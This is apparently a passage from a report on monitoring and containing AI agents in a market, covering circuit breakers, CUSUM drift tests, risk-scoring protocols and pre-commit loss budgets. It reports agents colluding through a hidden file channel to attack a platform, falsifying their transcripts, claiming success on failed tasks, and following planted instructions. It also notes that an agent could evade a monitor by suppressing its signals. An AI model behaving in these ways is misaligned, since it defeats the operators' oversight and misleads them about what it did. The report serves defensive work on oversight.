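On 250 tasks, the policy that stopped runs early solved 17 to 49 fewer than the policy that chose its tasks, depending on the budget, and did no better than taking tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing policy made no measurable difference. In another set of runs with a tight budget of two million tokens, the task-choosing policy solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for taking them in turn. However, it was given in advance how many tokens each task would use on average, which would not be available in a new market.

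The team then simulated monitors of adjustable accuracy. Stopping runs early began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. Monitors must be this accurate because a mistaken stop can lose a task the agent would have solved, while a correct one saves only the tokens the failing run had yet to use. On the SWE-rebench runs, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

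A high AUROC pooled across tasks is therefore a poor reason for a breaker to stop an agent mid-task. The breaker might mostly stop agents that accept difficult tasks, and their owners would learn to avoid those tasks. An operator should compare an agent with its own past results on similar tasks, or with other agents on the same tasks, and ask monitor vendors for the AUROC within a task. Knowing how difficult a task is helps more earlier, when the platform assigns tasks to agents.

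The study leaves open whether breakers can detect drift, because its agents never changed between attempts and a breaker can average over many tasks instead of judging a single run. In the invented market, sound agents caused harm in 1% of tasks and drifted ones in 40%. Suppose a monitor separates harmful tasks from acceptable ones with an AUROC of 0.90, and each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width. After about 20 tasks, a drifted agent's average score would typically be three standard errors above the average for sound agents. With an AUROC of 0.55, this would take about 1,900 tasks, or eight days of nonstop work at ten tasks an hour.

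The study also predicts task failure, not harm. Monday's forged invoices would have counted as successes because the agent paid them, while an agent that gives up on an unreadable invoice fails without hurting anyone. The replay measures the benefit of stopping an agent in tokens. A much less accurate monitor may be good enough if stopping an agent prevents a $400 loss, but the replay cannot show how accurate it would have to be.

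### When an accurate signal leads to a bad intervention

Acting on the predictions of an accurate failure detector can still do damage. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure, with an AUROC of 0.94 pooled across tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last step and let it retry, or added a warning. On a set of research questions, one agent's success rate dropped from 64% to about 38%, while another's hardly changed.

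Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = *p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*

so intervention helps only if *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*). In a simulated household where one agent failed about 89% of its tasks, a 50-task pilot gave *r* = 12% and *d* = 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best clearly established gain was 2.8 points. Such a pilot is cheap but rough, since an agent that fails 89% of 50 tasks leaves only five or six successes from which to estimate *d*.

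A breaker that halts an agent rescues none of its failing tasks, so *r* is zero unless another agent takes over.

### What watching agents one at a time misses

Agents can start acting together even when their operator tries to keep them apart. In a July 2026 security test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation group METR, found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked their own tasks to gather information for the group. It also found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly joined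 in.

The agents left messages by creating folders in a shared software store, which required only the permissions for installing packages. A monitor that compared each agent's actions with its permissions could easily have missed these messages. Counting how many agents were writing to the same part of the store might have revealed them. A market operator could similarly track how many agents start paying the same account, or how many change their habits within the same hour.

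These measures also rise for harmless reasons. Every bookkeeping agent gets busier at the end of the month, and a popular new supplier receives payments from many shops at once. Comparing each month-end with previous ones removes some of the false alarms. The effort is worthwhile because agents that act alike can cause large losses even when each stays within its own limit.

The same investigation exposed a weakness in model judges. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, in some cases by recording a different command from the one they ran. The falsifications were small, but a judge that relied on such a transcript would be scoring actions the agent never took. An operator should therefore get payment data from the bank's records and tool-call data from the tool's own log, neither of which the agent can edit.

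### What monitoring costs

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* breaks down the price of a model judge:

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × samples × tokens written

Prices vary about tenfold between cheap and expensive models, but how often the judge reads the record affects cost even more. Suppose an invoice produces 50 messages of 500 tokens each. A judge that reads the record once at the end processes 25,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole record after every message processes 637,500.

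*Insights Generator* (2026) gives list prices of $1 per million input tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $5 for Claude Opus 4.6. At sixty invoices a day, having the cheaper model read each invoice's record once at the end would cost $1.50 a day, while having the more expensive model reread it after every message would cost about $191. Output tokens would cost extra. *Insights Generator* also measured the cost of having models search a whole set of agent records for recurring faults. Depending on the system, one analysis cost $5 to $44 and took 15 to 48 minutes on average, which suits a weekly review better than a breaker.

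Running cheap checks first saves money and time. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a call to a model judge took 1.2 seconds. An average run included two actions to check, so judging both added 2.4 seconds. Simple rules and a small classifier settled most cases, leaving 3.1% of actions for the judge and cutting the average delay to 0.07 seconds. Anthropic used a similar arrangement for classifiers that look for policy violations in its models' output. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that this reduced the extra computing cost from 23% to about 1%.

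Storage costs are harder to estimate. In a Cisco survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries, 57% said that telemetry, the data systems record about their own operation, cost more than the infrastructure it covered (IT-Online, *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents*, 2026). The figure covers IT systems in general, and Cisco sells monitoring software. About a third of the British respondents said that surprise bills had led them to collect less data or keep it for a shorter time (ITPro, *Enterprises are being stung by unexpected AI bills*). Such cuts can leave a breaker without the older records needed to establish what is normal for an agent.

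Reviewers' time can be the tightest limit. In a market of 1,000 tasks an hour, a judge that flags 7.5% of tasks, as the one in the previous section did, would send reviewers 75 cases an hour. At five minutes each, those cases would keep more than six people busy full-time. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents produced far fewer alerts, raising about 1,000 of moderate severity across tens of millions of runs in five months. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. OpenAI says the monitor caught every case that employees reported separately, but nobody knows how many cases both the monitor and employees missed.

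Investigating a serious incident costs much more. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which pay for calls to AI models. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Drift that the simple checks miss never reaches the judge. For example, a filter that flags unfamiliar accounts would miss a series of inflated payments to a genuine supplier. An operator can reduce this risk by also sending the judge a random sample of tasks. In a market with 1,000 tasks an hour, forwarding the 3% that a filter flags plus a random 1% would give the judge about 40 records an hour.

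## Setting the limit at which the breaker trips

A lower limit stops a drifted agent sooner but causes more false trips. Sound agents also cause some harm, so any limit will produce late trips, false trips or both. But some rules detect drift sooner than others for the same number of false trips.

We can compare them in the simple invented market of 100 agents, where each agent does 10 tasks an hour. The 95 sound agents cause harm in 1% of their tasks, and the 5 drifted agents cause harm in 40%.

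### Counts and moving averages

Under the simplest rule, the breaker trips after an agent has done a fixed number of harmful tasks, such as five since admission. A sound agent reaches five after about 500 tasks, or 50 hours of work, so this rule eventually suspends every agent.

A moving average covers only recent work. The bookkeeping platform used one when it set a limit of five strange accounts in the last hundred payments. With a limit of five harmful tasks in the last hundred, a sound agent in the invented market falsely trips the breaker about once every 8,500 tasks. An agent that drifts to doing harm in 40% of its tasks trips it after about ten tasks, because its last hundred usually include one harmful task already and four more will reach the limit.

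This rule treats five harmful tasks in a row the same as five spread over a hundred, although five in a row is much stronger evidence of drift. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, accounts for their spacing.

### CUSUM step by step

CUSUM keeps a running score *S* for each agent, starting at zero. After every task, the operator updates it:

*S* = max(0, *S* + log-likelihood ratio)

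The log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of how probable the result is for a drifted agent divided by how probable it is for a sound one. In the invented market it has two possible values:

- **Harmful task:** ln(0.40 / 0.01) = +3.69
- **Acceptable task:** ln(0.60 / 0.99) = −0.50

The breaker trips when *S* reaches a limit *h*. With *h* = 7, a drifted agent's record might look like this:

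| Task | Result | Change | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Harmful | +3.69 | 3.69 |
| 3 | Acceptable | −0.50 | 3.19 |
| 4 | Acceptable | −0.50 | 2.69 |
| 5 | Harmful | +3.69 | 6.38 |
| 6 | Acceptable | −0.50 | 5.88 |
| 7 | Harmful | +3.69 | 9.56, trip |

Two harmful tasks in a row would have been enough to trip the breaker. After a single harmful task, eight acceptable ones bring the score back to zero. The score cannot go below zero, so an agent cannot use months of good work to offset later harm.

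For a drifted agent, the score rises by an average of *D* = 0.4 × 3.69 − 0.6 × 0.50 = 1.175 per task, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Detection therefore takes roughly *h* / *D* = 7 / 1.175, or about 6 tasks. The exact average is 6.6 because the score moves in jumps and usually overshoots the limit. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) gives an upper bound on the average delay, which is about 10 tasks here.

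They show that the average interval between false trips is at least *e*<sup>*h*</sup>. For *h* = 7 that is 1,097 tasks per agent. The 95 sound agents together do 950 tasks an hour, so the market could have a false trip about every 70 minutes. This interval is only a guaranteed minimum. The actual average, which can be calculated for a market this simple, is about 8,000 tasks per agent, or one false trip every eight or nine hours across the market.

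### What a higher limit changes

Raising *h* to 10 increases the estimated delay from 6 tasks to 8.5, so each drifted agent does about one more harmful task. The guaranteed minimum for the average interval between false trips grows to 22,026 tasks per agent, or 23 hours across the market. The actual average is about 140,000 tasks per agent, or one false trip every six days across the market.

*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false trip roughly follows an exponential distribution, so false trips come at irregular intervals, some very early. The owner of a sound agent that works nonstop has about a 19% chance of seeing a false trip within a week with *h* = 7, and about a 1% chance with *h* = 10.

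An operator can also start from the number of false trips that is acceptable across the whole market. *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025) runs a separate CUSUM for each of the *n* links in a network and raises the limit by ln(*n* + 1). For 95 agents, that adds ln 96 = 4.56 to *h*. A limit of 11.56 would guarantee an average of at least 110 hours between false trips anywhere in the market, but would add about four tasks of delay.

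Small drift takes far longer to detect. If an agent drifts from 1% to 3% harmful tasks, and the operator sets the test for that change, a harmful task now adds 1.10 to the score and an acceptable one subtracts 0.02. A drifted agent's score then rises by an average of only 0.013 per task. With *h* = 7, the delay is about 530 tasks, or 53 hours, and with *h* = 10 it is about 760 tasks. The damage is limited, since over 530 tasks the drifted agent does about 11 more harmful tasks than one that stayed at 1%.

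The guaranteed minimum is a poor guide in this case. With *h* = 7, the actual interval between false trips is about 170,000 tasks, so the operator can set a much lower limit. With *h* = 4, sound agents have a false trip about once every 8,000 tasks, as in the test set for 40%, and the delay falls to about 260 tasks. The table compares three rules that each produce a false trip roughly every 8,000 to 8,500 tasks.

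| Rule | Delay if drift is to 40% | Delay if drift is to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tasks in the last 100 | 10 tasks | about 300 tasks |
| CUSUM set for 40%, *h* = 7 | 7 tasks | about 700 tasks |
| CUSUM set for 3%, *h* = 4 | 10 tasks | about 260 tasks |

CUSUM detects the change it was set for slightly sooner than the moving average does, but it can be slower if the operator set it for the wrong amount of drift. The CUSUM set for 40% takes more than twice as long as the moving average to detect drift to 3%. An operator who expects both large and small drift can run two CUSUMs side by side, but this can produce up to twice as many false trips.

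### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that tasks are independent, that the operator sees harm immediately, and that both harm rates are known. All three assumptions can fail in real markets.

Harm often comes in clusters. An error in a supplier list can make a sound agent get several invoices wrong in a row. Suppose a sound agent that has just caused harm has a 20% chance of causing harm again on the next task, instead of 1%. With *h* = 7, the average interval between its false trips drops from about 8,000 tasks to about 500, which is less than half the supposed guarantee.

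Late reports delay the trip by their full lag. If complaints arrive a day after the task, a drifted agent working nonstop completes another 240 tasks before the score begins to rise, and 96 of them are harmful. With a week's lag, 672 are harmful. Changing *h* can prevent only a few of these.

Missing reports make the score itself take longer to reach the limit. Suppose victims report only a quarter of harmful tasks and the platform counts the rest as acceptable. A drifted agent that causes harm in 40% of tasks then appears to cause it in 10%, and its score falls on average. The breaker trips only when reports happen to cluster, which takes about 55 tasks instead of 7. An operator who knows the reporting rate can cut the delay to about 25 tasks by recalculating the ratios.

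A quick but inaccurate signal can therefore be better than an accurate one that arrives late. The model judge in the earlier example catches 90% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. If its mistakes are independent, a CUSUM on its flags with *h* = 7 has a delay of about 15 tasks and doesn't need to wait for complaints.

The third assumption, that the rates are known, is hard to meet because drift can take many forms. Flynn and Yoo propose a version of CUSUM that compares new data with stored samples of normal behaviour, so the operator does not have to describe the drift in advance. The operator still has to set the smallest change worth detecting.

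Detection can be much slower than the theoretical minimum when the probabilities are only estimates. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, used CUSUM to detect when a language model starts making things up. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM that assumed normally distributed data took 41 tokens. A trained network took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases it caught, but it missed more than two-thirds of all cases. With the missed cases included, its delays were 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the network's scores, which captured less than a quarter of the information available in the data.

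### Setting the limit from successful runs

An operator can set the limit from records of agents that did their work properly, instead of assuming harm rates. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) did this for an agent that operates a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agent attempted 361 tasks from a public benchmark and failed 71, but reported success in 64 of those failures.

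CURA is a runtime monitor that reads the agent's screenshots, actions and written reasoning without changing the agent. At each step it combines six signals, including how many tokens the agent produces and how often it writes phrases such as "going in circles", and adds the result to a cumulative sum (CUSUM). To choose the limit at which this sum raises an alarm, Kumar and colleagues used successful runs that they had not used to train the monitor. They started with a very high limit and kept lowering it as long as a statistical test could confirm that the share of successful runs raising an alarm stayed within a chosen maximum.

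The certificate guarantees, with 95% confidence, that false alarms stay within the budget. The main results were as follows:

| False-alarm budget | Successful runs that raised an alarm | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

Kumar and colleagues then randomly split the successful runs 200 times and tested each new limit on runs not used to set it. False alarms exceeded the budget in 2.0% to 6.5% of the splits, close to the 5% the method allows. The share of failures caught dropped to 24%, 41% and 56%. A much simpler CUSUM using only the token count caught 27%, 34% and 38%, so the extra signals helped only at the looser budgets.

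The certificate does not guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of failures. CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, but none on media-player and document tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently with the wrong result. Monday's invoice agent failed in much the same way. Kumar and colleagues add that an agent trying to evade the monitor could suppress several of the monitor's signals with little effort.

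The guarantee also holds only while successful runs resemble those used to set the limit. When the researchers gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled. After every model update, even a harmless one, a market operator would therefore have to set the limit again using successful runs from the new version.

The budget applies to each run, and a market has many runs. If every task in the invented market were one run, a false-alarm rate of 6.6% would produce about 60 false alarms an hour. That might be acceptable if each alarm only called in a second agent, but it would be far too many if each one suspended an agent. Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of stopping a run at every alarm, using a slightly looser limit. Stopping runs this way saved 28% of the tokens but reduced the share of tasks fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%.

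### Why most trips are false when drift is rare

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if the problem it looks for is rare. Let *π* be the share of runs that fail, *r* the share of failures that raise an alarm, and *f* the share of successful runs that do. Then

share of alarms that are real = *π* · *r* / (*π* · *r* + (1 − *π*) · *f*)

In the CURA tests, about 20% of runs failed. Alarms went off in 42.3% of the failed runs (*r*) and 6.6% of the successful ones (*f*). That made 30 real alarms and 19 false ones, so 61% were real. If only 1% of runs failed and *r* and *f* stayed the same, 10,000 runs would produce about 42 real alarms and 653 false ones, so only 6% would be real.

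The same happens with suspensions. Suppose one of the 100 agents in the invented market drifts each week, and CUSUM catches it every time. With *h* = 7, the sound agents have about 20 false trips a week, so roughly one trip in 21 is real. With *h* = 10, they have about one false trip a week, so nearly half of all trips are real.

A breaker can be worth having even when most of its trips are false. If a review takes an hour, 20 false trips block at most 200 of the week's 168,000 tasks, while a drifted agent that nobody stopped would carry out 672 harmful tasks that week. If reviews took two days each, the false trips would block up to 9,600 tasks, and the higher limit would be the better choice. Reviewers who find nothing wrong 20 times out of 21 may also start to approve agents without looking closely.

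### When harmless work raises the score

A rule that counts unrelated activity together can also cause false trips. Fernandez (2026) found such a fault in his own specification for controlling what agents do, *Agent Control Protocol*. The protocol gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the type of action, what it affects and the agent's recent history. In the standard setting, it approves requests that score up to 39, sends those from 40 to 69 to a person, and denies the rest.

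An agent with three denials within ten minutes enters a cooldown, which blocks all its requests for a set time (five minutes in one demonstration). Approved requests do not reduce the count, so when an agent in a simulated attack alternated forbidden transfers with harmless reads, the cooldown still began after its third denial, on the fifth request.

The fault was in a separate rule that added 20 points to the score if an agent had made more than ten requests in the past minute, whatever they were for. In a test, an agent read public data 11 times and then asked to make a payment from a sensitive account. The payment would normally have scored 50 and gone to a person. The harmless reads raised its score to 70, so the protocol denied it. Three such denials would have put the agent into a cooldown.

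To fix this, Fernandez counts requests separately for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. When he repeated the test, the payment scored 50 again. Eleven identical requests within one combination still led to a denial, so the change did not weaken that check. But it leaves a problem for agents whose ordinary work is repetitive, such as one that pays many wages from a single account.

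Two parts of the rule still apply to the agent as a whole. Three denials within 24 hours add 15 points to every later request, and a cooldown blocks every kind of work. In a demonstration with a real language model, hidden instructions in a weather report led the agent to attempt two fraudulent transfers, and the protocol denied both. It then also denied a genuine $50 transfer, because the test put all transfers in the highest-risk class, and this third denial triggered the cooldown.

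Fernandez also checked the protocol with software that explores every state a simplified model can reach. With one agent, the software covered about 3.1 million distinct states and found no violation of the rules, such as the rule that the system always denies requests during an active cooldown. It also confirmed that an agent flooding the system with requests is eventually denied. A run with two agents reached 4.3 billion states without violating the safety rules, but the disk filled up before the run could cover every state.

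These checks cover only short histories and one or two agents, and they omit some factors in the risk score. They cannot show that the limits are well chosen. They also did not reveal the fault, because the model counts requests per agent, as the faulty version did, and no property required separate counts for separate kinds of work. Fernandez leaves a formal check of the repaired version to future work.

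## Acting before a transaction is final or after a loss is seen

Even with a well-chosen limit, a breaker that counts losses trips too late to stop a payment that can't be reversed. An operator could instead estimate the possible loss from each action and block the action before it is final if it would push the total too high. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared the two approaches in *The Irreversibility Budget*, using a simulation of a company's purchasing agents.

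### Fifty agents and one price alert

Each of the fifty agents buys for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company will risk up to $250,000 per trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 ticks. Together, the agents normally place about one order every 40 ticks. Then a supplier's price alert gives every agent a good reason to buy immediately. For 50 ticks, each agent is a hundred times as likely to order as usual, which produces about 125 orders, compared with about 24 in the rest of the day.

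A typical order is worth about $15,000. The company can recover 75% of an order's value on average, so it loses 25%. The table shows the average total loss over 300 runs.

| Control | Loss as a multiple of the $250,000 tolerance |
|---|---|
| Gates that check each order's size and each agent's rate | 2.4 |
| Breaker that sees losses 50 ticks late | 2.2 |
| Breaker that sees losses instantly | 1.03 |
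| Shared budget, charged before each order commits | 0.48 |

The gates approved every order, and losses under them exceeded the $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs. Losses under the budget never exceeded it. With 1,000 agents, the loss under the gates reached 48 times the tolerance. That figure follows from arithmetic, since twenty times as many agents place twenty times as many orders while the tolerance stays the same.

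### Why the breaker was late

The simulated breaker stops the whole fleet once observed losses reach $250,000. If there is no lag in observation, losses exceed that limit only by the amount lost on the last few orders. With a lag of 50 ticks, the burst ends before any of its losses reach the breaker, so the result is almost as bad as having no breaker.

An operator could compensate for a shorter lag by setting a lower limit. The study's settings imply an average residual loss of about $4,000 per order, so the burst costs about $10,000 per tick. A breaker with a ten-tick lag would overshoot by about $100,000, so it should trip at $150,000. But a day without a burst already costs about $100,000, so once the lag exceeds about 15 ticks, any limit low enough to keep losses within the tolerance would also stop the fleet on an ordinary day.

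A breaker that counted orders would help more than one that waits for losses. Losses may take time to appear, but the platform can count orders immediately, and in the burst they jump from one every 40 ticks to five every two ticks. Such a breaker could trip within a few ticks, after perhaps $30,000 of losses. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler did not test one, so their results are evidence against breakers that wait for losses but offer little evidence about breakers that use an earlier signal.

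Even an early signal becomes less useful as the fleet grows. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 agents would lose about $200,000 per tick in a burst, and a delay of one tick would use up most of the tolerance.

### Price, reserve, confirm or cancel

The budget works like a hold on a credit card. Each agent has a ledger, and so do the workflow it belongs to (a group of agents working on one job) and the company that owns them all. An order goes through four steps:

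1. **Price.** A trusted service outside the agent estimates the residual loss. It charges the amount that 95% of such orders stay below, which in the simulation is 52% of the order's value.
2. **Check.** The system tests whether the charge fits on every ledger from the agent up to the owner. If it would overdraw any of them, the system denies the order.
3. **Reserve.** If the charge fits everywhere, the system adds it to all the ledgers before the order goes out.
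4. **Confirm or cancel.** When the order commits, the charge moves from "reserved" to "committed". If the agent abandons the order or recovers the money, the system releases the charge.

In symbols, an order with charge *c* goes ahead only if, on every ledger,

reserved + committed + *c* ≤ *B*

where *B* is that ledger's budget. Suppose an agent has $30,000 left on its own ledger, its workflow has $60,000 and the company has $15,000. An order for $40,000 carries a charge of $20,800. The agent and the workflow have room for it, but the company does not, so the system denies it. An order for $25,000, with a charge of $13,000, goes ahead.

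The budget's average result of 0.48 follows from these charges. A full ledger of $250,000 covers about $480,000 of orders, which lose a quarter of their value on average, or about $120,000. Orders that lose less than expected offset those that lose more, so charging each order at its 95% level leaves about half the tolerance unused.

Checking a shared budget and reserving part of it must happen as one indivisible step. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of 10. Each sees that nothing has been spent and spends 6, for a total of 12. Neither agent made an error, because neither could see the other's spending. To prevent this, the operator can keep one ledger that checks the total when each transaction commits, or give each agent a fixed quota. Quotas need less coordination, but an agent that runs out cannot use another's unspent share.

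This race also occurs with real AI services. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) had agents delegate work to sub-agents that drew on a shared budget for model calls. Without a lock on the budget, they overspent in all 30 runs. With a correctly locked counter, they overspent in none.

Reserving ties up extra money because the system must set aside the most a call might cost. Khan's default estimates reserved four to six times the actual cost. A more exact method brought the reserved amount close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. These tests covered spending on AI services, where the provider reports the bill soon after each call, and the residual loss on a purchase is much harder to establish.

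### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

The fourth step assumes that the system has an accurate record of what happened to the order. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe how a reasonable-looking refund leads to overspending. An owner allows two payments, one each for agents A and B. Both agents send their payments, but the reply to A's gets lost, so the system eventually marks A as failed and returns its share to the pool. B spends that share, and then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three payments.

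Zhu and Wang's solution keeps the charge on the ledger until there is authenticated proof that the payment succeeded or failed, however long that takes. They proved mathematically that this keeps spending within the budget under stated assumptions, such as that every payment passes through a trusted gateway. Test results with simulated crashes, duplicate messages and late payments were consistent with the proof, but the tests didn't involve a real payment provider.

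This conflicts with one of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's proposals for a budget that is running low, which is to let old reservations expire. Expiry is safe if the agent never sent the order, but it can recreate the third payment if the agent did. The safe rule reduces throughput, because each unresolved payment ties up budget that other agents could use, and a payment provider that is slow to confirm could block much of a market's work.

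The system also cannot always undo a mistake by cancelling a transaction. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with €1,500 for a trip that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the agent over budget. It cancels the hotel, then finds that the flight is not refundable. Reserving €900 before booking the flight would have left €600 and stopped the hotel booking. Cancelling can also come too late in a less visible way, since a supplier may already have acted on an offer that the agent then withdraws.

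### The useful work a budget turns away

In the purchasing simulation, the budget let through all ordinary orders before the burst but only 14% of the orders in the burst. The budget was then used up, so later orders had to wait until it renewed, even though they were unrelated to the price alert.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways to recover this work:

- **A larger budget** admits more of the burst but weakens the protection. With a budget of twice the tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs.
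- **Sub-budgets** keep one workflow from using up everyone's share. When a rogue workflow drew on a single shared ledger, the others completed 48% of their work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the budget raised this to 89%.
- **Re-authorization** lets an authority approve extra orders at a limited rate. With up to 50 approvals per budget period, 93% of the orders after the burst went through, at the price of $75,000 in additional exposure.

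The study records that $75,000 separately and does not count it as a breach, because someone approved it. An operator comparing the budget with other controls should add it back. On average, the total would still be within the tolerance.

A budget that counts each order by its residual loss also lets through more value than a cap on face value. In a mix of refundable and final orders, it let through 1.8 times as much, because refundable orders used up little of the budget. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times when the orders were more alike.

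Loss under the budget stays near 0.48 times the tolerance for a fleet of any size, but the amount of work the budget admits also stays constant. With the study's settings, 1,000 agents would place about $7.6 million of orders outside the burst. The budget has room for only about $480,000, so it would turn away most ordinary work. No admission rule can solve this problem for a company that expands its fleet twentyfold without accepting more risk.

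### When the price is wrong

The ledger can only add up the charges it receives. The simulation tested what happens when those charges are too low.

| Fault | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Charges at half the correct level | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers labelled as refundable | 77% |
| Recovery falls from 75% to 25% during the burst | 59% |
| The same fall, with charges corrected after five ticks | 39% |

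When charges are too low, the ledger shows room that does not exist, and nothing alerts operators to the error. Setting them too high visibly reduces throughput. At four times the correct level, only 5% of the proposed value went through. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that operators should err on the high side, since they can see the resulting delays and correct them.

The 59% comes from a shared trigger, such as fifty companies' worth of goods reaching the resale market at once. Each order then loses 75% of its value on average, but the charge is still 52%. Correcting the charge helps only if it happens almost immediately, and a correction after ten ticks was no better than none. During the burst, orders add about $21,000 of charges per tick, enough to fill even an empty budget in twelve ticks. A budget can work before losses appear, but there can still be a detection delay because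 somebody has to notice that the prices are out of date.

The mislabelled transfers show why an agent must not choose its own label. In the proposed design, a trusted registry identifies each action from the tool and the request, and charges any action it does not recognise at the highest matching rate. Such a registry is difficult to build even without an attacker. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) drafts one for 536 tools that agents use, with five classes of reversibility. The draft could be compared with hints from the tools' makers for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 of these, and for 33 of the 118 the hint made the action look easier to undo.

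Their registry's ratings are not definitive either. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. One source of disagreement is whether an action still counts as reversible if an outsider might have seen the result. Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one of their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed both the agent's edit and a legitimate change someone else had made later.

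### What constructed prices can support

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that only a control that reserves before commit stays safe as the fleet grows. Their simulation supports part of this conclusion. Regardless of the exact numbers, it clearly shows that checks on individual orders cannot limit their total, and that a breaker that waits for losses will overshoot when losses arrive faster than it can detect them.

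The budget's perfect record is weaker evidence. The researchers used the same known distribution to generate the losses and calculate the charges, so every charge was accurate except where they deliberately introduced errors. A real operator would have to estimate residual losses from past orders, few of which may have gone badly. The simulation also left out refunds, so it did not fully test the cancel step. The authors acknowledge both points and call conservative pricing the central open problem.

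They also looked for shared triggers in 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them carried out the same external action. This is good evidence that a shared input can make many agents act alike. But the benchmark's designers planted the instructions, so the result cannot show how often this happens in a market. The benchmark also has no record of money lost, so the drop in recovery from 75% to 25% remains an assumption.

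The ledger would probably not be the bottleneck. Reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 microseconds in the memory of a single machine, but a real ledger would take longer because it would have to save each entry and coordinate between machines.

### Where a breaker is still the right tool

Whether a breaker can wait until after the event depends on how easily the action can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can only be compensated for at a cost, and those that nobody can repair. For the first two classes, tripping the breaker late does little harm. If the bookkeeping platform held each payment until the evening, it could let the agent work and, if the breaker tripped at noon, delete the morning's bad payments. Reserving a charge for each payment would only slow the work down.

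Harms that no one can price in advance also need a breaker. A seller's agent that leaks phone numbers or overstates the condition of used goods causes damage, but it is not obvious how much to charge before each message. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler accept that data exposure and damage to reputation are hard to put on the same scale as money. A breaker can act on a count of incidents without a price for each.

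A budget also does not detect drift. It would charge the careless invoice agent the same amount for paying a forged $490 invoice as for paying a genuine one, so the agent could continue until the shared budget ran out and the sound agents had to stop too. A breaker would remove the drifted agent and leave the rest of the budget to the others.

Drift tests and sub-budgets therefore work best together where actions are final. A test such as CUSUM needs several tasks to detect drift, and a sub-budget limits what each agent can lose in the meantime. If prices are correct, an agent with a $5,000 sub-budget can lose at most $5,000, however many tasks detection takes.

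### Approvals that are out of date at commit

A check made before a transaction commits can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 on its own. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires a senior reviewer. If the system relies on the earlier approval, it pays the claim without that review.

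Bhadane and colleagues propose recording the facts behind each approval and cancelling it if any of them change. They replayed 42 scripted cases, including 15 in which an approval went out of date. Their system caught all 15, stopping 14 actions beforehand and reversing one afterwards. The comparison system caught none, but the researchers had built it never to recheck an approval, so any system that rechecked at the time of payment would have compared well with it. Their system also gave human reviewers more work, raising the share of actions sent to them from 11.6% to 32.6%. Two of the four authors give email addresses at runctrl.ai, which suggests a commercial interest in this kind of control.

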